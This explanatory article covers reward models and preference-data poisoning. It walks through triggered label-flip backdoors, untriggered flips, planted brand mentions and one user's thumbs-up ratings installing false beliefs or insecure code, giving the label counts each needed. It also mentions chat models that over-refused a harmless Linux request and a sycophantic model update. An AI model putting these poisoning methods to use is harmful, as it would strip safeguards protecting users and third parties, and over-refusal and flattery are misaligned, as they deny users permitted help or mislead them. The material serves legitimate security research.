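# How one user's deliberate ratings can poison a personal reward model

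## Reward models, preference labels and models fitted to one person

A personal reward model is a program that scores an AI system's replies according to one person's taste, which it learns from that person's ratings. The system then leans toward replies that score well. Researchers build such models because people disagree about what makes a good answer, such as whether it should be three lines long or show the full working. Learning from one person's ratings also gives that person some control over matters that have little to do with taste. A user who rewards every reply that does what they asked, and marks down every refusal and warning, supplies training data that consistently favors compliance, and no one else's ratings offset it.

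How much one user can change a model's behavior depends on how training turns ratings into behavior. Most personal models reuse the training method developed for models that serve everyone.

### From a label to a score

A preference label is a person's judgment that one reply is better than another, or a thumbs up or down on a single reply. A reward model is trained on preference labels to give any reply a score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which engineers add a small final layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of a prompt and a reply into one number.

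People find it hard to put a number on a reply and fairly easy to say which of two they like better, so training has to infer the numbers from the comparisons. The standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every reply has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge picking reply A over reply B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

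P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If reply A scores 3 and reply B scores 1, the gap is 2 and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a person would choose A about 88 times out of 100. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the gap counts. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, and a gap of −2 gives about 12%.

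Training runs the formula in reverse. For each labeled pair the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

For the earlier pair with a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose A, as predicted, and 2.13 if the person chose B. Each label pushes on the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. The expected label therefore pushes with a strength of 0.12 and the surprising one with 0.88, about seven times as hard. This means a confident prediction doesn't make a reward model especially resistant to labels that contradict it, and the first few contradictory labels push hardest.

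When labels disagree, they push the gap between the two replies' scores in opposite directions until the pushes balance. If 88 of 100 raters prefer a refusal to some request and 12 prefer the compliant reply, training on those labels settles at a gap of about 2 in favor of the refusal. For the 12, the other 88 are opposing labels, meaning other people's labels that counteract their own. If all the labels agree, there is no balance point. Each new label widens the gap by a little less than the one before, and the gap keeps growing until training stops or an added penalty holds it back. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to make a single pass through the data, to avoid fitting it too closely.

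A thumbs up or down rates one reply rather than comparing two. Developers can fit a reward model to such labels with a related loss that raises or lowers that reply's score.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and the pairs are independent, with no effects from individual annotators. Real ratings often break these assumptions. The assumption about annotators matters most here because the formula has no term for who gave the label. In a shared reward model, which learns from many people's pooled labels, a careless or malicious rater's judgment counts as much as a careful one's.

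### From a score to behavior

A reward model only scores replies, so developers also have to train the policy, the language model that writes them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages. Developers first fit the reward model to the preference labels, then train the policy against it. In this second stage, the policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. No person rates anything during this stage. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the first stage and 31,000 for the second.

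The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and training that pushes hard enough will find the places where the two come apart. Lambert describes policies that learned to write long, confident answers of no extra use, or to repeat rare words that the reward model happened to overrate. Developers therefore add a reference anchor, a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The second stage then maximizes

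average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that drift. Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy's probability for each reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

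A toy case gives a feel for β. Say that only two replies to a request are possible, and that the starting model refuses 99% of the time. A reward model now scores the compliant reply 2 points above the refusal. With β at 1, the best policy complies about 7% of the time. With β at 0.5 it complies 36% of the time, and with β at 0.25, 97%. The labels and the scores are the same in all three cases. (Real training only approximates this solution, so the figures show the direction and rough size of the effect.)

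Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages by training the policy directly on the preference pairs. Training raises the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the starting model. The reward model is only implicit, and a reply's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model.

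A system can also use the scores without retraining the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates several candidate replies and the system shows the one that the reward model scores highest. This method can only choose among replies the policy generates, so if every candidate is a refusal, the user gets a refusal.

### What the ratings are about

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. It can be a bare no, a no with reasons, or partial compliance, where the system answers only part of the request. A caveat is a warning, condition or admission of uncertainty attached to an answer.

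*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, found that shared reward models often scored partial compliance lowest of all the response strategies, although users liked it best. On a set of harmful requests, two of the reward models ranked full compliance highest whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. The safety margin, which is how much higher a shared reward model scores a refusal than a compliant reply to the same harmful request, therefore varies between models and can be negative before any user has rated anything.

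Users also have honest reasons to mark refusals down. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Llama 2's chat model, asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), replied that it could not help harm "any other living being". Claude 2.1 refused a similar question about Python processes. A thumbs down on either refusal is good data. Users often complain about hedging too, which Lambert counts among the common signs that training has pushed a chat model too far toward its reward.

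### Poisoning

Poisoning means supplying false or strategic training data to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, uses "label flipping" for the case where the attacker can change only the labels. Someone who can only rate replies is in a similar position.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor.

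The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered, is the usual measure of an attack's size, but it can mislead. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted the same 250 documents in the training data of models of very different sizes. The documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor took hold about equally well in both, so at least in that setting, the number of poisoned documents predicted the attack's success better than the poisoning rate did.

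The poisoning rate is even less informative for a model that learns from one person. If that person rates strategically throughout, the rate is 100% after three labels and after three thousand. The useful measures are the number of labels and how far each one moves the model.

### One user who supplies every label

The loss for a personal reward model is the Bradley–Terry loss from above, summed over only that user's pairs. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss and addresses the problem that one person gives very little data. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with language models, the users kept for the study had an average of six conversations each. A separate model trained on so few examples would fit chance features of those examples, and simply pooling in other users' labels would mix in conflicting tastes. Designers therefore tend to start from a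 model shaped by many people's labels and let the individual's labels adjust a small part of it, in some designs only a few weights.

Other people's labels set the starting point and may fix which aspects of a reply the personal part can score, but they do not enter the user's own update. When the user prefers a compliant reply to a refusal, that update does not include 88 contrary judgments that would help preserve the score gap. The change is limited by the starting point, the small number of labels from the user, the limited training on them and, once the scores are used to train the policy, the reference anchor.

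A user who knows that their ratings shape a personal reward model, or finds it out by trial, may choose the compliant reply in every pair and give a thumbs down to every refusal and caveat, including those they privately think sensible. They don't need a trigger to hide the model's new behavior, because there is nobody to hide it from except perhaps the provider. They also don't need technical skill or access to the model's internals. Their labels look exactly like those of a sincere user who is tired of being lectured, and have the same effect on the model. Whether to call the result poisoning or personalization depends on the user's purpose, which the data don't record.

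A hired annotator who corrupts a shared model is in a very different position from a user who rates a personal one. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, study an attacker who is one of many people paid to write prompts and compare replies. The attacker marks the more harmful reply as the better one, but only on prompts that contain a secret trigger, because the developer would notice if the model behaved badly for everyone else. Honest annotators supply the rest of the data. The attacker's influence also ends with the first stage, since the reward model does the scoring in the second. Rando and Tramèr found it much easier to corrupt the reward model than to carry the corruption through to the policy. A user whose personal model keeps learning has no such cutoff, because they can rate what the system writes after each update.

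An annotator who plants a trigger in a shared model harms the developer and everyone who relies on the model, none of whom agreed to the change, and anyone who learns the trigger can then use it. Vassilev and colleagues would class this as an integrity violation, in which the attacker forces a system to work against its intended purpose and can exploit the trust that other users place in it. A user who retrains their own system fits the category they call misuse enablement, which means deliberately getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The provider's other customers are not affected, as long as the personal part of the system is used only for that user.

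The owner's restrictions mostly exist to protect third parties, though, who bear the main risk if a system that used to refuse now helps with something dangerous. The user may be harmed too, because a person who has trained away every caveat will not be warned about a drug interaction. Lambert's example of a model that agrees too readily is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model told a user who felt like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Many people used that model and could notice the fault and complain, but the only person in a position to notice a fault in a personal model is the one whose ratings produced it.

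## 2023–2024: mislabeled preferences in a shared reward model

When developers began training language models on pooled preference labels, they assumed the labels were noisy but honest. Annotators get tired, misread replies and disagree about what counts as harmful. These mistakes go in all directions, so most cancel out, and a large pool dilutes the rest. In the earlier example of 88 raters against 12, if one of the 88 switched sides out of malice, the score gap would fall only from 1.99 to 1.90, which would hardly change the policy's behavior.

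Most of the experiments below reuse Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset. For the harmlessness part, each annotator wrote prompts that invited harmful replies, read two replies from a language model and marked the less harmful one. Nobody screened the labels for sabotage. The labels were so noisy that a reward model trained on them matched the annotators' choices on only about 73% of new pairs, close to the best anyone had managed with this data. Training on these labels still made policies much less harmful, so the noise didn't seem to matter.

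### An annotator with a secret trigger

Rando and Tramèr instead tested the malicious annotator described earlier, who mislabels only prompts that carry a secret trigger. The attacker wants a universal backdoor, so that anyone who adds the trigger to any harmful request gets a harmful answer, even on topics the attacker never wrote about.

The researchers simulated a saboteur because collecting a new dataset with a real one in the workforce would have cost too much. They took the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, added a trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B) from Meta's open model Llama 2. They tested the models on about 2,200 comparisons held back from training, once unchanged and once with the trigger added to every prompt. The accuracies below are the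 share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmless reply higher.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

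Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to cut the smaller model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73% to about 42%, so it scored the harmful reply higher more often than not. Its accuracy without the trigger did not change, so ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor.

The table also shows why extra poison eventually stopped helping. A reward model that ranks 73% of pairs correctly would score 27% on triggered prompts if the trigger reversed every ranking. The 7B model reached 28% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 27% at 10%, so by then the reversal was practically complete.

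Choosing examples carefully helped the attacker little at this stage. When Rando and Tramèr flipped only the pairs with the widest gap between the harmless and the harmful reply, triggered accuracy at a 0.5% poisoning rate was 49%, which made the attack slightly weaker than random flips did. Flipping only pairs with prompts about murder gave 54%. By 4%, all three methods had about the same effect. Six other triggers worked about as well as the original.

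### Why the policy was harder to corrupt

Corrupting the policy took about ten times as many labels as the 212 that corrupted the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies against the poisoned 7B reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage. They then generated replies to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A reward model trained on clean data scored the replies for harmfulness, with the trigger removed from the prompt so that only the reply affected the score. For both sizes of policy, the universal backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons, and was stronger at 10%. Replies to prompts without the trigger stayed as harmless as before.

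The gap between 0.5% and 5% exists largely because the attacker has no part in the second stage, where the reward model can only reward harmful replies that the policy itself produces. Such replies are rare at first because the policy has already learned to imitate mostly harmless ones. Both stages also used the same prompts, so the poisoning rate determined how often the trigger appeared in the policy's training. It appeared in one prompt out of 200 at 0.5% and one out of 20 at 5%. A higher rate therefore makes the reward model's reversal more confident and gives the policy more chances to earn a reward for a harmful reply.

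Two variations lowered the threshold to 3%. The first was to run PPO for two epochs (full passes through the training data) instead of one. The backdoor then worked, though less well than with 5% poison and one epoch. Two epochs at 3% poisoning expose the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with about 2,130 for one epoch at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts. Souly and colleagues later found the reverse for documents in pretraining data, but they varied the size of the dataset, whereas Rando and Tramèr varied only the number of passes and compared a single pair of settings. The second variation was to poison only prompts about murder. That also worked at 3%, but the harmful behavior hardly spread to other topics.

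Rando and Tramèr suggest another possible reason for the policy's robustness. Annotators disagree so much that the method has to tolerate label noise, and this tolerance may extend to small amounts of poison. They didn't test the idea, and it fits their own results poorly. A tolerance for bad labels should show up in the reward model, which is trained on the labels, but the reward model failed at 0.5%.

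Before reinforcement learning, the policy had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Rando and Tramèr tested whether poisoning that step alone could create the backdoor, using the 5% and 10% rates at which the full process had worked. The trigger did not produce harmful replies to new prompts and topics. They credit the difference to reinforcement learning's ability to generalize. Imitation makes a particular reply to a particular prompt more likely, while a poisoned reward model has learned something close to a rule that the more harmful reply scores higher when the trigger is present. It applies that rule to whatever the policy writes, on any subject. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the attack harder to carry out, but it also spreads the behavior once the attack works.

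The experiment had several limits. The replies in HH-RLHF came from Anthropic's models rather than Llama 2, so the attacker could not tailor prompts to the model under attack. Some training runs produced garbled or useless text until the researchers adjusted settings such as the strength of the reference anchor. The setup also assumed that nobody checks labels and that both stages use the same prompts, as in Anthropic's 2022 description. Rando and Tramèr thought an attacker might not reach 5% in practice, since 2,100 comparisons is a lot for one annotator in a large workforce. They also warned that curation gets harder when developers collect feedback automatically from millions of chat users. Researchers tested that route with one ordinary user in 2025.

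### Training the policy directly

DPO trains the policy directly on the attacker's labels, with no separate reward model in between. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the attack in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, first released in 2024. They used the same 42,537 comparisons and the same kind of triggered label flip on three 7B models, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the replies to 200 test prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

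With randomly chosen flips, DPO was about as robust as PPO, and the attacker had to poison 4% to 5% of the data. DPO was less robust when the attacker chose which labels to flip. In DPO, as in reward-model training, a label changes the model most when it contradicts the model's predictions. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on the clean data, used it to find the pairs where a reversed label would contradict it most, and flipped only those. On Llama 2, after five epochs, flipping 0.5% of the labels this way produced an average harmfulness rating of 3.42. Random flips gave 2.26 at the same rate and needed 4% of the data to reach 3.43.

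This result is the source of the claim that 0.5% is enough to poison DPO, and it depends on several conditions:

- It took many epochs. After two, the chosen flips had pushed the rating on Llama 2 only to 2.09, against 1.99 for random flips.
- It varied by model. On Mistral the attack was weak at 0.5% and took hold clearly at 1%.
- The attacker needs a copy of the model trained on the clean data, which an outside annotator would rarely have. A substitute model may not help much, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%.
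- At 0.1%, or about 43 pairs, choosing the flips made no difference.

The 0.5% figure is best read as the share a well-informed attacker would need to flip. An ordinary annotator would need to flip closer to the 4% to 5% that random flips required.

Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection and found no gain in the reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-level training structure protects against selection, because the policy never learns directly from the labels. Their results also complicate the explanation of why supervised imitation failed to produce a universal backdoor, since DPO doesn't use reinforcement learning either, yet it produced backdoors that worked across many kinds of harm. DPO, like a reward model, trains on both the better and the worse of two replies, while imitation trains only on the chosen one. This difference may explain why the trigger's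 effect generalizes, though neither group isolated the cause.

Two training settings made DPO easier to poison. Harmfulness rose with the number of epochs, as it had with PPO. It also rose with lower β, the strength of the reference anchor, as the toy case with two replies would predict. The developer controls both settings, so the number of labels an attacker needs depends partly on the developer's choices.

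Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to catch the poison before training. Methods from image classification that look for examples with unusual internal representations or training gradients did not pick out the poisoned pairs. Dropping the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that false labels fit badly, did not help either. Dropping the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the deliberately chosen flips but missed most of the random ones. The low-loss filter may have worked better because triggered flips all agree with one another, so training fits them easily. Filters that look for badly fitting labels rely on the older assumption that false labels are scattered mistakes.

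### More models and broader triggers

These numbers came from a few small models, so it was unclear how far they would carry over to others. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same DPO attacks on 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one attack, 3% of the preference pairs were poisoned to make the model name a chosen brand or political topic whenever a trigger appeared. Averaged over four targets, the attack raised the share of replies that named the target by 0.7 to about 82 percentage points, depending on the model.

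Model size did not reliably predict vulnerability to the attack. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the attack's success rose from 8 points for the smallest model to 78 for the largest, while in Llama 2 it fell from 67 points at 7B to 12 at 13B. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining data, architecture and training methods explain the spread, but they do not separate the effects of these factors.

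They also flipped 5% of the labels in a second dataset to make one quality of the replies worse when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness scores fell by 21% to 58% depending on the model, while honesty scores never fell by more than 12%. The damage therefore depends on which quality is targeted as well as on the number of flipped labels. IPO, a variant of DPO that limits overfitting, was the most resistant of five training methods tested on Llama 2 7B. Its average drop in helpfulness and harmlessness was about 23%, compared with 30% for DPO.

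Fu and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly linearly with the rate. The frequency itself therefore looks flat at low rates and then climbs steeply, which may partly explain why other experiments seem to show a threshold below which poison does nothing. This pattern also means that a failed attack at 1% is weak evidence that the same data would be safe at 3%.

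The early attacks used fixed triggers, such as a rare word or a set phrase, and PoisonBench showed that paraphrases of a trigger worked only partly. In the 2025 follow-up, *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues made the trigger a type of message. Their backdoor activates when a user angrily asks for help with violence, whatever the wording. They generated thousands of angry messages and picked a varied, representative set for the poisoned data.

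At a poisoning rate of 1%, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 71.7% of violent requests that came with angry messages it had not seen in training, compared with 47.8% for a model poisoned with a fixed word. At 10% poisoning, the rates were 85.6% and 51.2%. Both kinds of poisoning left the rate of harmful replies on ordinary inputs at about the same level, 23% to 28%. The attack also worked with PPO, though slightly less well. Six existing defenses helped little at a 10% poisoning rate. The best, which merges the poisoned model's weights with another model's, reduced the attack's success on unseen messages from about 76% to 53%.

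Someone has to know the secret word to benefit from a backdoor with a fixed trigger, but an angry user sets off a trigger like the one in Dutta and colleagues' experiment without knowing that it exists. The attacker still has to write or edit prompts, which people who only rate replies cannot do.

### Flips without a trigger

An annotator who can't change the prompts can still mislabel pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested this on Mistral, flipping harmlessness labels while leaving every prompt unchanged. Carefully chosen flips on 25% of the data had about the same effect as random flips on 50%. Even random flips were significantly more effective with a trigger in the prompt than carefully chosen flips without one.

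Flipping a random 50% of the labels leaves no net preference for either kind of reply, so a policy trained on that data mostly fails to learn harmlessness rather than learning to be harmful. An attacker who wants the policy to prefer harmful replies would need to flip more than half the labels or choose carefully which ones to flip. Pathmanathan and colleagues called even 25%, or more than 10,600 comparisons, impractical in a real annotation project.

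Two other attacks from the same period seem to contradict this, because both worked without a trigger when 5% or less of the data was poisoned. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make the policy write longer replies, which would raise costs for users and providers who pay by the amount of text. Their method, RankPoison, flips 5% of the labels in a safety dataset, choosing pairs in which the longer reply had lost and a flip would do little damage to the safety ranking. After PPO training, the poisoned 7B policy wrote a longer reply than the clean one on 73% of test prompts, and average length grew from 63 tokens to 86 (a token is a word or part of one). When the flips were chosen at random from the pairs in which the longer reply had lost, the poisoned policy's reply was longer on 57% of prompts. In another run, the same approach taught the policy to use exclamation marks,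 which appeared in 76% of its replies, compared with under 2% for the clean model.

The labels in that dataset record which of two replies is less harmful, not which is longer. Before poisoning, the reward model scored the longer reply higher in 42% of pairs, a slight lean toward brevity, so the attacker's 5% of labels had little existing preference to overcome. The same labels had a smaller effect on harmlessness, which the honest annotators had judged directly. Random flips raised the share of harmful replies from 7.4% to 13.7%, even without a trigger. RankPoison, which avoided the flips most damaging to safety, raised it to 9.9%.

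Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculated the minimum number of label flips such an attack needs when the attacker can change only the labels. In the simplest case, the language model turns each reply into n numbers, called features, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights. For N pairs of replies, let θ_O be the list of honest label probabilities and θ_A the list the attacker wants to impose, where each entry is the probability that the first reply wins. Let Φ be a table with one column per pair, containing the difference between the two replies' features.

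When training reaches the lowest possible loss, the weights depend on the labels only through the product Φθ. Two sets of labels with the same product give the same reward model. The attacker can therefore replace the planned changes, θ_A − θ_O, with any other set of changes ζ that satisfies

Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O),

provided that every probability stays between 0 and 1. The cheapest attack is the smallest ζ that meets these conditions, which standard optimization software can find. If there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of flips have the same effect and some of them are much smaller than others. Flips whose effects cancel out, for example, can simply go.

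Kusaka and colleagues applied this method to the flips that RankPoison had chosen and then trained policies with DPO. The method cut the number of flips by 20% to 30% on the full HH-RLHF dataset of 160,800 pairs, and by 8% to 13% on a safety dataset of about 74,000 pairs. It did not reduce the number on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which had fewer pairs than the models had features. Using fewer flips weakened the attack on HH-RLHF. The policies still wrote longer replies, but the increase was smaller, and it fell by half for the smallest model.

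The calculation assumes an attacker who can see every label and knows the reward model's features, so it describes a worst case for the developer. It also predicts that, when the features stay fixed, a reward model with fewer features can be steered with fewer mislabeled preferences. That is a reason to be wary of personal reward models in which only a few weights adapt to the user, although Kusaka and colleagues did not test one.

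*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the other attack that needed no trigger, assumed a stronger attacker who could add new preference pairs. The planted replies in these pairs mentioned a chosen company, organization or group in a positive or negative light. The added pairs equaled about 1% of one dataset, built from Reddit votes, and just under 5% of the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The poisoned reward models scored the planted reply above the reply people had originally preferred in 80% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the sentiment.

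The researchers repeatedly ran best-of-N sampling with 32 replies per prompt, training the policy on the winners before each new round. They counted a combination of target, sentiment and dataset as a success if the share of replies mentioning the target as intended trended upward and ended at 10% or more. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations had succeeded. Positive mentions were much easier to produce than negative ones. For 10 of the 12 positive combinations, at least 95% of the top-ranked replies praised the target, often in response to unrelated prompts.

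The failures point to the same bottleneck that slowed Rando and Tramèr's attack, which is that a reward model can only favor what the policy writes. In the experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the attack succeeded whenever the policy produced the intended mention in more than 5.3% of its samples after supervised training. They therefore recommend taking the data for supervised training and for the reward model from different sources. When they ranked the poisoned policy's replies, a clean reward model seldom picked the planted kind until most of the replies were of that kind.

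Honest annotators had not judged reply length or a soft drink's reputation, so almost no honest labels opposed the attacker's on those points. In HH-RLHF, annotators had judged harmlessness, so nearly every honest label counted against the attacker. A trigger removes this opposition because no honest prompt contains it. On triggered prompts, all the labels come from the attacker and agree. The worked calculation below uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between opposed and unopposed labels into label counts. On the same data and model, flipping labels at random required 4% to 5% of the data with a trigger and about 50% without one. Flipping chosen labels required 0.5% to 1% with a trigger and about 25% without one.

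The percentages for untriggered flips are a poor guide to a personal reward model, because it took 10,600 comparisons to outweigh other people's labels, which the user of a personal model does not have to do. That user is closer to the attacker who was the only person labeling the triggered prompts, for whom 212 labels were enough to reverse a reward model's judgment.

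## 2025: one ordinary user with thumbs up and thumbs down

The annotators in the 2023 and 2024 experiments had jobs that put them close to the training data. A customer of a chat product has much less control over that data. The product typically shows one reply with a thumbs up and a thumbs down beneath it. The customer chooses only the prompt and the rating, and the policy writes every reply.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why developers thought such ratings carried little risk. Other users' ratings would dilute any one person's, training on preferences seemed to change a model's tone and style more than its knowledge, and users can't write the replies that the model trains on. The researchers then tested an attacker who works within these limits. They released the work in July 2025 and revised it for ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

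Some real users already reward replies that a provider would not want to reinforce. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a case from chat logs in which a user expressed approval after bypassing the model's safety training. It is unclear from the log whether the user hoped to change the model or was simply pleased.

### What a single rating does in training

Hillel and colleagues mainly used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that trains the policy on single ratings instead of pairs. Like DPO, KTO tracks how far a reply's probability has moved since training began. Let r be the logarithm of the reply's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Let z be the average of r over the replies that the policy would give to the same prompt. The loss for one rating is

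thumbs up: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

thumbs down: 1 − σ(β(z − r)).

A thumbs up pushes the reply's probability up and a thumbs down pushes it down. The push is strongest when r equals z, as for every reply at the start of training, and weakens as the reply moves away from the average in either direction. Hillel and colleagues use a loose reference anchor, with its strength β set to 0.1. At that value, the push on an approved reply falls to half its initial strength only when the reply has become about 45 million times more likely, relative to the average. For a 20-token reply, that means each token has become about 2.4 times as likely.

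### Two hundred ratings for an animal that doesn't exist

In the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, an open 7B chat model, on 2,000 rated replies. Of these, 1,800 came from a public dataset that represented ordinary users, and 200 came from the attacker. The attacker wanted the model to accept that an invented animal was real, so they gave a thumbs up to replies that described the animal and a thumbs down to replies that denied it existed.

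The researchers then had the model choose between a false statement about the animal and a correct one. The original model picked the false statement 5% of the time. After training on the attacker's ratings, the model picked it 51% of the time, or 65% if the rated conversations had also contained the test question. In a comparison run where the attacker also wrote the replies, the model picked the false statement 97% of the time.

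The damage was hard to see from outside, since the model's score on a short general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% before training to around 60% after the attack. One person could plausibly give 200 ratings in a few evenings.

### Ratings can reinforce only what the policy writes

A user, like a poisoned reward model, can favor only replies that the policy writes. If the policy already gives the wanted reply every time, approval changes nothing. Ratings therefore change the policy most when it gives the wanted reply only some of the time.

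Suppose the policy has only two possible replies and gives the wanted one with probability p, and the user always rates that reply thumbs up and the other thumbs down. At the start of KTO training, the average push per rating toward the wanted reply is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. A rating therefore has roughly 25 times less effect at 1% than at 50%. At 1%, a user who tries 100 times also has a 37% chance of never seeing the wanted reply. The same arithmetic applies to someone who wants compliance from a policy that almost always refuses.

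Hillel and colleagues phrased requests so that the policy would produce the planted statement in some samples and a normal answer in others. The statement appeared in 68% of samples from Zephyr and 47% from Qwen 2.5, both 7B models. It also appeared in 43% of samples from GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model. They could not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so this result shows only that a much stronger model will also write the text an attacker needs.

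### Picking the false answer and writing it

The rise from 5% to 65% measures how often the model chose a falsehood presented in the test. When Hillel and colleagues asked the model an open question about the animal, it mostly answered as it had before the attack. The original answers persisted in every combination they tested of 1,000 to 5,000 training examples and poisoning rates of 10% to 40%. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model repeated the planted claims in 16% of its answers.

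The researchers also tried to plant false financial news, and to make the model write insecure code by rewarding programs that skip a standard security check. The table gives the rates after training. The open-ended figures in the first two rows come from the team's conference poster.

| Planted behavior | Forced choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 65% | 11%, with many more ratings |
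| False financial news | 81% | 8%, with many more ratings |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The news result is weaker than it looks, because the untouched model already picked the false headline 34% of the time. Only the code result carried over to normal use, and it took just the standard 200 ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the insecure version, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often. To assert that an invented animal exists, the model had to replace its usual answer with a new one. If they are right, ratings are better at making a model's existing behaviors more or less common than at teaching it new ones. But they tested only three tasks on a small model, so some other difference between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

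In the comparison run, where the attacker also wrote the replies, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of its open-ended answers after the same number of poisoned examples. So 200 examples were enough for KTO to install the belief. The customer was at a disadvantage because the ratings applied to replies given in contrived conversations, and what the model learned there carried over only partly to a plain question. Someone who rates replies to the same kind of request they want to change would not face that gap, provided the model gives the reply they want.

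DPO shows a similar split. When Hillel and colleagues used it in place of KTO, they measured an effect of 11% in the forced choice and 5% in open-ended answers. This is far weaker than the KTO result, though they call the two comparable. Their wording leaves unclear whether the 11% is the rate itself or the increase over the original model, but either way it is well below 51%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports on DPO training with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The models came to assign the poisoned reply a higher probability than its rival, yet often didn't write such replies when given new prompts. One explanation the paper offers is that DPO trains the difference between two replies and doesn't directly make the poisoned one likely.

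Because a reward model scores replies that already exist, it works much more like the forced-choice test than the open-ended one. Forced-choice results are therefore a rough guide to how easily ratings can change a reward model's scores, and open-ended results to how much of that change reaches the text a user sees. This reading fits Rando and Tramèr's finding that the policy is harder to corrupt than the reward model.

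### Does the number or the share of poisoned samples matter?

One customer among hundreds of millions could influence a shared model only if the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. Hillel and colleagues tested this with the false news by varying the number of poisoned ratings and adding up to 10,000 ordinary ones. The effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned ratings. With 100 among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 81% when 200 poisoned ratings made up a tenth of a much smaller dataset.

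Ordinary ratings gave little protection, and Hillel and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while ratings of recipes and essays push it in directions unrelated to the stock market. Very few of the ordinary ratings, if any, would have opposed the poisoned ones. The experiment therefore shows that diluting poisoned ratings with ordinary ones is a poor defense, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work against users who marked the false headlines down.

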